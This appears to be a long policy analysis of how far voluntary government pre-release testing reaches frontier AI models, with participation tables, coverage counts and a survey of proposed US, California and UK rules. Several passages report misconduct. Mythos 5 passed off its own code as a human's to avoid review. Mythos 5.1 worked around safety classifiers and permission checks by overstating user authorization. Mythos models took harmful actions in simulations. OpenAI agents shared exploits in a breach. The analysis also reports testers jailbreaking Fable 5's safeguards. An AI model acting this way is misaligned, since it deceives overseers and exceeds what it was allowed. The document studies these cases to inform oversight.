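| Microsoft | May 2026 | None named | None known | None | Nothing to explain |
| xAI | May 2026 | None named | Unknown | None | Too little evidence; signs of indifference |
| Meta | None announced | None known | Muse Spark | 2024: American companies should follow American rules. 2026: still settling details | Mostly outside causes, some confidence |
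| Mistral | None announced | None known | Unknown | None | Too little evidence; signs of indifference |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai | None | None | No request known | None | Outside causes |

A gap in the table does not prove that no test took place. In its survey answers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, OpenAI said that government testers sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. It also said that outside testers need its approval to publish what they learned before a release. If xAI's arrangements are similar, its silence about government tests of Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence that none took place than it seems.

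### Concealment

None of these records clearly shows concealment. Only Anthropic's fits the pattern that concealment would produce, because the company gave British testers a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026 and then withheld the stronger Mythos 5.1. The White House request better explains that change.

xAI is the hardest developer to judge. A company that had successfully hidden a danger would leave a record much like xAI's, with few published tests and no named outside testers. There is one piece of evidence against concealment. By the Future of Life Institute's account, xAI's own tests showed that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, and the company published them. That is an odd thing for a secretive company to do, though it tells us nothing about hacking or weapons.

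Concealment therefore has little support, but nobody can rule it out while the companies' internal documents and most government test results stay private.

### Confidence and indifference

None of these developers has publicly said that it declined a government test because it trusted its own testing. Meta comes closest. In April 2026, when Meta had no agreement with the American center, its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that the company's safeguards "reduce catastrophic risks to acceptable levels" for release in its own app. But Meta never gave this as a reason for going without a government test.

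Meta also let eight outside organizations test Muse Spark, according to the Future of Life Institute, and its outside testers could get a helpful-only version. Meta told the institute that they finished before the model went into broad use inside the company. OpenAI's outside testers finished testing GPT-5.5 only after broad internal use had begun. Meta would not have gone to this trouble if it had been sure it had nothing to learn.

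Meta seems to have objected to the government's terms. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) reports that Meta's policy team was in tense negotiations with the Commerce Department in June 2026. Meta had also promised earlier to share information with governments and other companies, and it claimed to have kept that promise by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, which was an unusual interpretation. That position was easier to defend when Meta also published the models' weights.

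Confident and indifferent developers both decline tests, but they respond differently to new evidence. A confident developer has looked for danger and believes there is little, while an indifferent one has not looked very hard or does not expect to bear much of the harm.

Suppose again that a test costs 5. A confident developer would lose 100 in a disaster but thinks the chance of one is 2 percent, so it expects testing to save it 2 and declines. If a rival's test result persuades it that the chance is 10 percent, the expected saving rises to 10 and it takes the test. An indifferent developer already thinks the chance is 10 percent but would lose only 20, so it also expects to save 2 and declines. Even if it raised its estimate to 20 percent, it would expect to save only 4 and would still decline. Sharing test results could persuade the confident developer to test, but the indifferent one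 needs a reward or a penalty.

xAI and Mistral look more indifferent than confident. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about release. The company pays outsiders to report security flaws, but its program excludes flaws in how its models behave. The reviewers also found that Mistral, which has published no safety framework, consistently plays down the risks of frontier AI. Its leaders may sincerely believe those risks are small, which would be confidence of a kind, but it has published few tests that could support the belief. All this describes how the two companies handle safety in general. Neither has explained what it thinks of government testing, so indifference remains an inference.

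Z.ai behaved more like a confident developer that changed its mind. It told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing GLM-5. But after GLM-5.3's hacking ability surprised the company, it let security partners examine that model before publishing the weights.

Z.ai's decision to publish GLM-5.3 is good evidence that a developer can be overconfident about the danger of a release. The only evidence that overconfidence leads developers to decline tests is part of Meta's delay.

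### Outside causes

Outside causes, such as haste and the White House request, explain most of the documented cases, including the models Anthropic withheld, Google's late submission and much of Meta's delay.

In the earlier example with six developers, an innocent reason for declining cut the risk by about three-quarters because it made the decliner a random developer. The real reasons did not affect models at random. Companies hurry most when they have a strong model to sell, and the White House's request was about new frontier models. Even if the developers' motives were harmless, the tests missed Claude 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1, which were all among the most capable models in the world when they came out.

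### Do better-rated developers join first?

Responsible Care attracted chemical companies that polluted more than their peers. If government testing worked the same way, the developers that signed first would have worse safety practices than the rest. Two sets of outside ratings allow a rough check of this.

The Future of Life Institute's newest index, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent every company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six area grades. The results depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

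Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the safety commitments they had made to the Biden administration. They split the eight commitments into 30 items and gave a company a point for each item that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76 percent. xAI has no score because it had not signed the commitments.

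Both ratings give credit for outside testing, so any match between them and the order in which developers joined is partly circular. The index counts testing before release toward its risk assessment grade. Wang and colleagues gave a point for sharing information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic earned, because they had signed with the American testing body. They gave another point for letting outsiders attack a model.

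The table shows the scores with and without these parts. The experts graded whole areas, so one indicator can't be removed from the index, and the adjusted figure leaves out risk assessment entirely. That figure comes from the published letter grades, which are rounded.

| Developer | American agreement | Index score, out of 4.3 | Index without risk assessment | White House items met | Without the two testing items |
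|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 24 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 2.28 | 2.06 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 28 |
| Google | May 2026 | 2.01 | 1.88 | 23 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not rated | Not rated | 22 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| xAI | May 2026 | 0.65 | 0.40 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Meta | None announced | 1.32 | 1.00 | 20 of 30 | 19 of 28 |

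The two developers that signed first have the best index scores. The order of the five American companies stays the same after removing either the grade for risk assessment or the grade for information sharing, which rewards companies for joining other voluntary schemes and answering the institute's survey. But the index grades rise and fall together, perhaps because a company that publishes a lot gives the experts more to praise in every area.

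The adjustment shrinks OpenAI's lead over Microsoft in the White House scores from three items to one and leaves Anthropic, Google and Microsoft tied, although Anthropic signed 20 months before the other two. Only Meta's score clearly differs from the others. Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in 2024, so their scores describe the companies' practices well before Google and Microsoft signed and before Meta came under pressure.

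There is no sign that the worst developers rushed to join, as the worst companies did in the chemical industry, and some sign that a weaker developer stayed out longer. xAI is an exception because it joined before Meta despite a much lower score. It also scored below Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no agreement with either government. Access agreements are therefore a poor guide to safety practices when comparing companies from different countries.

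The order of the ratings is also unstable. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI came fourth and Meta sixth in the previous edition. Six months later Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. xAI had not returned the survey this time, which may have lowered its rating.

A voluntary pledge cannot distinguish careful developers from careless ones if nearly all of them sign it. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers included both the best- and worst-rated American developers.

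### What so few developers can show

Five American developers appear in the index. Two joined early, two joined late and one had not joined, and this division matches the order in the index's previous edition perfectly. Five developers can be divided this way in 30 ways, so if joining had nothing to do with safety practices, the chance of a perfect match would have been 1 in 30. Meta and xAI trade places in the newest edition, which raises the chance of a match at least as good as the actual one to 1 in 10. The newest ratings alone would therefore give little reason to rule out coincidence.

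Even these odds are too generous, because the calculation treats each company's decision as independent. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements that were announced on the same day, when all three could expect the government to demand their models soon. OpenAI and Anthropic also already had agreements when the experts graded them, so the testing may have improved their practices or at least given them more to report.

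A handful of cases can still disprove a general rule. Anthropic has the highest index score but withheld a model, and xAI received a failing grade a few weeks after signing an agreement, so accepting or declining a test does not by itself show whether a developer is careful. There are too few cases to estimate how often decliners are dangerous, or to separate the effects of safety culture, size, nationality and government pressure, which tend to go together.

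### Were the most dangerous models tested first?

The same history can also be read as the opposite of adverse selection: if danger grows with ability, voluntary testing reached the most dangerous developers first. The developers that signed in 2024 were at the frontier and largely stayed there, and their models led on hacking tests in 2026. Grok 4.5 came close behind, while Meta, the last to come forward, and the Chinese developers were further back.

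Voluntary testing might concentrate on the leading developers for good reasons. Governments put most effort into getting access to the strongest models. A developer that sees signs of danger in its own tests, and is willing to act on a bad result, gains more from an outside check than one with a weaker model. Testing the leaders' models also shows governments what the followers' models will probably be able to do several months later.

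This reading explains the order in which developers joined at least as well as the safety ratings do, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the most capable developers are also the best rated. It does show that a developer joining late doesn't prove that the tests missed the worst risks. But it doesn't account for safeguards. xAI received a failing grade for current harms, partly because people used Grok to make sexualized images of real people, including minors. A model slightly behind the frontier can do more damage than the most capable one if it refuses fewer harmful requests or if anyone can download it.

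The favorable reading is also weaker for individual models than for developers. The frontier companies signed first, but the models they are known to have withheld from testing or submitted late were among their strongest. Press attention may partly explain this pattern. Journalists ask about missing tests when a model is famous, so companies could have skipped testing weaker models without anyone noticing.

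## How much of the frontier the tests reach

Journalists mostly notice when famous models go untested, so the cases they uncover can't show how often developers skip a test. Measuring coverage requires a list of every major release in a given period and a rule for which ones count as tested.

### From an agreement to a useful test

Government testers can learn much about a model's danger only if the developer has an agreement with them and submits that particular model before release. They also need enough time and access, for example to a helpful-only version, and they need to test for the danger in question, because a hacking test doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

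A release that fails any one of these conditions drops out, so the shares multiply. Suppose that 80 percent of major releases come from developers with agreements, that these developers submit 75 percent of those models before release, and that testers examine half of the submitted models fully for the risk in question. Coverage is then

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30

Only 30 percent of releases get a full test, although an official could truthfully say that developers with agreements make 80 percent of them.

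With the same numbers, coverage would rise most, to 60 percent, if testers fully examined every submitted model. It would rise to 40 percent if the current signatories submitted every model, and to 37.5 percent if every remaining developer signed and behaved like the current signatories. Signing the remaining developers is the easiest step to announce, but it would help least in this example.

### Which releases to count

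Measured coverage depends heavily on what counts as a major release. *July 2026 AI Releases* (Sankrityayan, 2026) called July the busiest month yet, with flagship or near-flagship models from four major developers and the first models from two newcomers. DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), a marketing firm's list of new models, grew from 100 to 121 entries between 29 August and 8 October. Many of the additions were cheaper or smaller versions that no government would spend weeks testing, so counting them all would make coverage look worse than it is.

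A very strict definition of the frontier would include only models that set a new record, such as those Epoch AI lists for its index of general capability. It would leave out models just behind the leaders, including Grok 4.5, which came close to the restricted American models on a hacking benchmark.

The count here uses a rule between these two. A release counts if it was the strongest model its developer had offered to anyone outside the company, and two versions of the same model launched together count once. The rule excludes Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic said did not advance its capability frontier, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic rated no more capable overall than Fable 5. It also excludes Opus 5.5, which launched at about the level of Fable 5.1; GPT-6 Sol, which ranks below GPT-6 Astra; and Google's cheaper Flash models. One Flash model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, did go to the US government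 early.

The count covers releases from May to November 2026 by the developers compared in the previous section, plus the Chinese company Xiaomi, whose MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the highest-rated open-weight model on DemandSphere's list in September. It excludes Microsoft and DeepSeek because neither had a release that clearly met the rule. That leaves 21 releases from ten developers.

### The count

The table shows whether each government had the model before release. The American column covers access by any federal body, because officials outside CAISI also review models. "Unknown" means that public accounts do not establish whether the government had the model.

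| Developer | Releases | Date (2026) | US government | UK AISI | Known length of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Unknown | Yes | 2 to 3 days for safeguards |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Unknown | No | |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unknown | Unknown | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Yes | Unknown | About a month |
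| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Unknown | Yes | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | September to November | Unknown | Unknown | |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | July to September | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, Muse Wonder | July to October | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | 6 October | Unknown | Unknown | |
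| Z.ai | GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 | June, August | No | No | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 16 July | No | No | |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | No | No | |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 22 September | No | No | |

The Chinese entries are "No" because neither government's scheme was open to Chinese developers, although both governments tested some of these models after release. GPT-5.6 is the least certain "Yes" because officials saw it for about a month before the limited launch, but accounts of technical testing refer to the period before the general release on 9 July.

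The lower bound counts only the known tests. The upper bound treats every unknown as a test.

| Measure | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 releases, tested by either government | 3 (14%) | 16 (76%) |
| 15 closed American releases, tested by either government | 3 (20%) | 15 (100%) |
| The same 15, tested by the US government | 1 (7%) | 15 (100%) |
| The same 15, tested by UK AISI | 2 (13%) | 14 (93%) |
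| All 10 developers, at least one release tested | 2 (20%) | 6 (60%) |
| 5 American developers, at least one release tested | 2 (40%) | 5 (100%) |

The bounds are far apart because the companies and governments publish little. For the closed American models, the public record is consistent with governments having tested anywhere from three to all 15 of the releases. No release is known to have been tested by both governments before launch.

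The upper bound is too high, and the lower bound is probably too low. The White House official who explained the September request said that reviewing new frontier models first was American policy. Anthropic had promised expanded early access in June, and the August framework reportedly covers models like the latest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. So it is reasonable to guess that the US government also examined Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models. That would bring the total to eight, which is 53 percent of the 15 closed releases and 38 percent of all 21 releases.

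The remaining seven closed releases are from xAI and Meta, and some were close to the leading models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third in Artificial Analysis's index at release, behind Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, although that score was for a version available only to selected partners. If officials examined these seven releases too, coverage of the closed frontier could be nearly complete.

Counting agreements suggests wider coverage. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May, Gold wrote in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that they completed the list of the top American AI companies. Four of the five American developers in the table have an announced agreement, but those four made 11 of the 15 closed releases (73 percent) and 11 of all 21 releases (52 percent). An agreement also doesn't show how thorough any test was. If governments tested eight of the 15 closed models, and half of those tests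 fully examined the main risks, coverage of the closed frontier would be 27 percent, close to the figure in the invented example.

### Three days with Fable 5

The British test of Fable 5 shows that testers can get a model before release and still run short of time. Anthropic let UK AISI attack the final version of the model's safeguards against use for hacking however it liked. Within a few hours, the team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack using software tools, but could not reliably get it through a long one.

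The institute described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window", and it was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had said it expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The institute's test lasted less than three days, so it could hardly show whether they would.

Before release, government testers found a weakness in the safeguards, which was neither fully explored nor serious enough to make Anthropic delay the launch. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed its export controls because Amazon had found a way around the same safeguards. Nobody has said whether Amazon's method was related to the one the testers found.

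The test also found things that a larger private effort had missed. By 5 June, Anthropic's public jailbreak competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated took about 1,000 hours. They produced two successful attacks on individual tasks and no universal jailbreak. The comparison is inexact because the contestants attacked similar safeguards on a weaker model, could not automate their attacks, and had to complete whole tasks. Still, it suggests that testers' level of access matters as well as the hours they spend.

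Releases also come in bunches, which makes testers' time scarcer. Between 1 and 3 September, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each released their strongest model yet. If testers had received all three in mid-August, they could not have finished UK AISI's full sequence of tests, which takes several weeks, on any of them before release.

### Models in use before release

A test tied to a release cannot cover a model that only the developer's staff and AI agents are using. The breach of Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, arose from such use. According to Nolan's summary of the researchers' account, OpenAI's agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work through notes they left one another.

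One way to measure the gap is by time. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 120 days before launch and the government tests it for the last 30. Even if the test stops any dangerous use from the first day of testing, it affects only 25 percent of the period of internal use. If the company never releases the model, the test affects none of that period, and the model does not appear in a count of releases.

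Companies have become more careful about this period, mainly by checking themselves. Last Week in AI reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks after the incident and published new development standards on 18 August. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended before staff could use it. The company also isolated the model more strictly and monitored everything it did, including its written reasoning, but reported that Astra's behavior was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

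Anthropic also used Mythos 5 extensively inside the company before releasing it. The model once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in less than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The company judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks. DemandSphere notes that Google's own teams use Gemini 4 Argon without its hacking safeguards.

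Government testers get some view of this period. A UK AISI team attacks the monitors that frontier companies use internally, and it published early lessons in July. Testing a monitor can be more useful than testing a single model, because the same monitor may watch many models over several months. But this work is also voluntary, and testers see only what the company lets them see.

### Which dangers the tests look for

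The American framework selects models by hacking ability alone. The Federation of American Scientists says the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Under the separate CAISI agreements, officials can test for biological and other risks, but the public does not learn which models they have tested for those risks.

Britain's AI Security Institute tests for more dangers, covering chemistry and biology, hacking, and autonomy, which includes a model's ability to speed up AI research or copy itself to other computers. It found that models' success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to more than 40 percent. But most of the evaluations of new models it published between April and October 2026 concerned hacking, or misbehavior in hacking tests, according to its blog. The exceptions include an April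 study of whether recent models would sabotage AI safety research and an October study of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools. The institute may keep its more sensitive biology results private because they could help an attacker.

Mythos 5 is one of the best-documented cases of testing before release. Anthropic's system card has sections on the institute's tests of hacking ability, safeguards, behavior, and how easy the model's reasoning is to monitor, but none on a British test of biological risk. Anthropic was least sure of its own judgment in this area. It concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Government experts with classified knowledge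 could have been most useful on this risk.

Another way to measure coverage is to count pairs of a model and a danger. Fifteen closed releases and three dangers (hacking, biological weapons, and models acting against their instructions) make 45 pairs. Known tests cover at most five of them: hacking for Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and misbehavior for Mythos 5 and perhaps Astra. That is 11 percent of pairs, while 20 percent of releases had at least one known test. The true number of tested pairs is higher, because testers do not publish everything they examine.

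Outside testing may be most needed for misbehavior. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real-world behavior. British testers, who had seen Mythos 5 target real people in July, could not check the improvement before Mythos 5.1 was released.

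### How much computing a test allows

A test can also miss a danger because it stops too early. To keep costs down, testers limit how many tokens an AI agent can use on a long task. These limits used to matter little because many older models soon stopped making progress however long they ran, as the AI Security Institute explained in March 2026. Newer models can recover from mistakes and keep going, so a low limit may end an attempt that would have succeeded.

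The institute tested the effect by running the same tasks with increasingly large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8 percent of the tasks in the institute's own hacking set were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

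The institute also measured each model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. For the strongest models, the estimated horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The institute had previously used the smaller budget to estimate how fast hacking ability was improving. With the larger budget, the trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper.

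These results matter for any rule about which models need a review. If a government reviewed only models with a hacking horizon above 8 hours, a model that scored 2 hours with the small budget would not be reviewed, even though it would easily qualify with the large one. Nobody outside the American government knows what budgets its classified benchmark uses.

Low computing budgets distort hacking tests more than many others, because extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds. On a set of health questions, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A low score on a hacking test is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the score has stopped rising with the budget. AISI now runs its tests at several budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget must be for the result to be informative.

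Testers limit the tokens used per attempt because of cost. At Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, one attempt costs $25 with 2.5 million tokens and $500 with 50 million. Ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would then cost $19,500 or $390,000. At the higher figure, one set of tests on one model would use about 4 percent of the American center's yearly allocation. Discounts for rereading the same text could remove most of this cost. Developers can also donate computing power, as Anthropic promised American officials in June, but testers then depend on the developer for the means to test properly as well as for the model.

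On 3 July, the UK institute warned that low-budget tests could distort decisions about whether to release a model (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). It had made a similar point a few weeks earlier in its own evaluation of Mythos 5, noting that higher token limits would probably improve the model's performance.

### Why covering developers does not cover the risk

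Coverage by developer makes testing look most complete, because one tested model can make a whole company count as covered. It also doesn't account for differences in risk between models. Suppose governments test nine of ten releases. Each of the nine carries one unit of risk, and the untested one, a much stronger model, carries 11. The tests reach 90 percent of releases but only 45 percent of the risk. If the untested model's developer also submitted one of the nine, coverage by developer would be 100 percent.

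The share of releases tested can also understate the share of risk tested. If governments had tested only the strong model, they would have covered 10 percent of releases and 55 percent of the risk. The three known tests in the count were of Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which were among the most capable models when they came out. The share of the risk from closed models that governments examined before release is therefore probably higher than the lower bound of 20 percent.

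How much higher depends on which releases go untested. In the earlier six-developer example, the risk was 0.159 when a random developer declined and 0.645 when the most optimistic one did. In practice, the leading open-weight models were released without a government test. They are worse at hacking than the best closed models, but their users can remove the safeguards.

A test of a model's ability also covers only part of the risk from its release, because that risk depends on the safeguards, the number of users and what they can do with the model. British testers spent longer with the model behind Fable 5 than with the finished safeguards meant to make it suitable for general release.

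## Rules that would remove the choice to decline

UK AISI had less than three days with Fable 5's finished safeguards before Anthropic released the model. A developer in a voluntary scheme can also decline to take part, withhold one model from testing, or use a model internally for months before anyone outside the company sees it. Legislators in Washington, California and Brussels have proposed or passed rules that would remove some of these choices, but each set of rules leaves others available.

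### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations of advanced AI and the government could block dangerous models. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer.

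The table compares the bills. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds and deadlines are those of the July version.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Private verifiers with a government license | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only the largest need a verifier | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models |
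| Can the government block a release? | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, every release needs approval | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Does internal use count? | For reports and emergency orders | The license applies to release | Yes, testing comes before internal use |
| When it takes effect | Main rules due within 180 days | Once the regulator can issue licenses | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |

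The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Any company training a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual outside audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verifier, which can see their internal records at any time. The analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* puts this top tier at about five companies.

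Those companies could no longer go without an outside verifier. But the verifier judges whether the company's framework and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and the summary lists no requirement to test each model before release. A developer could still launch a model before any outsider had examined it, as Google apparently did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might check written plans more than results, as Responsible Care's certifiers may have done.

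Verifiers would also depend on the companies they assess. The top tier has only about five customers, so a verifier that loses one loses up to a fifth of its market. The July version of the bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now choose their own.

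Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people, or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge either in court.

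This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so sudden halts like the one in June would be harder to impose. In the earlier calculation, even a confident developer would take a test if halts were arbitrary, but not if they were predictable. The largest companies would have a legal duty to use a verifier in place of the threat of arbitrary halts, while smaller developers would lose a reason to volunteer without gaining that duty.

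Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version also barred states from adding their own rules on audits and transparency, and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. A reporting channel matters most when a company hides a danger from its verifier, because employees may know about it. The November revision lets states set stricter rules. It also adds the risk that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves to those the bill covers, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

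The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, so a developer could no longer choose which models to submit. Licensing also changes who is hurt by a late submission. When Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release, the delay did not hurt Google, but the testers lost the chance to act before the release. Under a license, a developer that submits late delays its own launch. Schiff had argued in September that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors inside it (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Such monitors might notice dangerous internal use, but the approval requirement applies to release.

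The SAFE AI Act would close the most routes around testing. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use, which would cover cases like the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The indifferent developer in the earlier example, which stood to lose only 20 in a disaster, would take the test voluntarily if liability raised that loss above 50.

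The draft's main weakness is the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the regular tests would begin in September 2028. Developers made 21 major releases from May to November 2026, and at that pace they would make about 54 more during the wait. The emergency powers would help during that time only if officials already knew a model was dangerous.

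None of the bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still pending before House committees months after its introduction, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a minimum that states could exceed. Maloy's support makes it the only one of the three whose latest version has a Republican sponsor.

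Anthropic's rival draft bill would give the government less power over developers, letting it block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A rival Senate draft from September would let Washington block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

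### The White House's auditor deadline

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers board oversight, audits and internal controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it set no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the signers, which include Meta and xAI's owner, SpaceX, added deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027.

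An auditor would give Meta and SpaceX an outside check that does not depend on government testing. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The companies and officials have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor (IT之家, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制*, 2026). A company could meet the deadline for having an auditor by hiring one in December, but still limit the audit to paperwork, avoid difficult tests, and release several models before the report arrived.

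### California, Britain and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers can meet these requirements without submitting a model for government testing. On 18 November 2026 California published a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. Under its recommendations, the state would place independent monitors in AI companies, issue emergency shutdown orders, and cap the use of AI to improve AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

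On 7 December California senators introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). Monitors could see how a company uses a model internally, which a test before release misses. A shutdown order would be used only after someone had recognized the danger.

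Britain has moved less toward compulsory testing. Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he defended the voluntary system by saying that UK AISI already received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. He did not list Meta or xAI, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 less than two months later. By December the business secretary had rejected compulsory testing, fearing that Britain would lose access to foreign technology.

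A British law could also conflict with an American request like the one in September. In the earlier example, the threat of punishment at home raised the cost of a British test from 5 to 17. The test was worth 5.92 to a developer that saw a 2 percent chance of danger and 13.6 to one that saw 10 percent. Suppose Britain banned the sale of untested models, and British sales were worth 10 to each company. Taking the test would then be worth 23.6 to the more worried developer, which is above the cost of 17, so it would stay in the British market. The test would be worth only 15.92 to the more confident developer, which would leave. If British sales were worth 15, both would stay. The minister's fear is therefore reasonable for a market where developers earn little.

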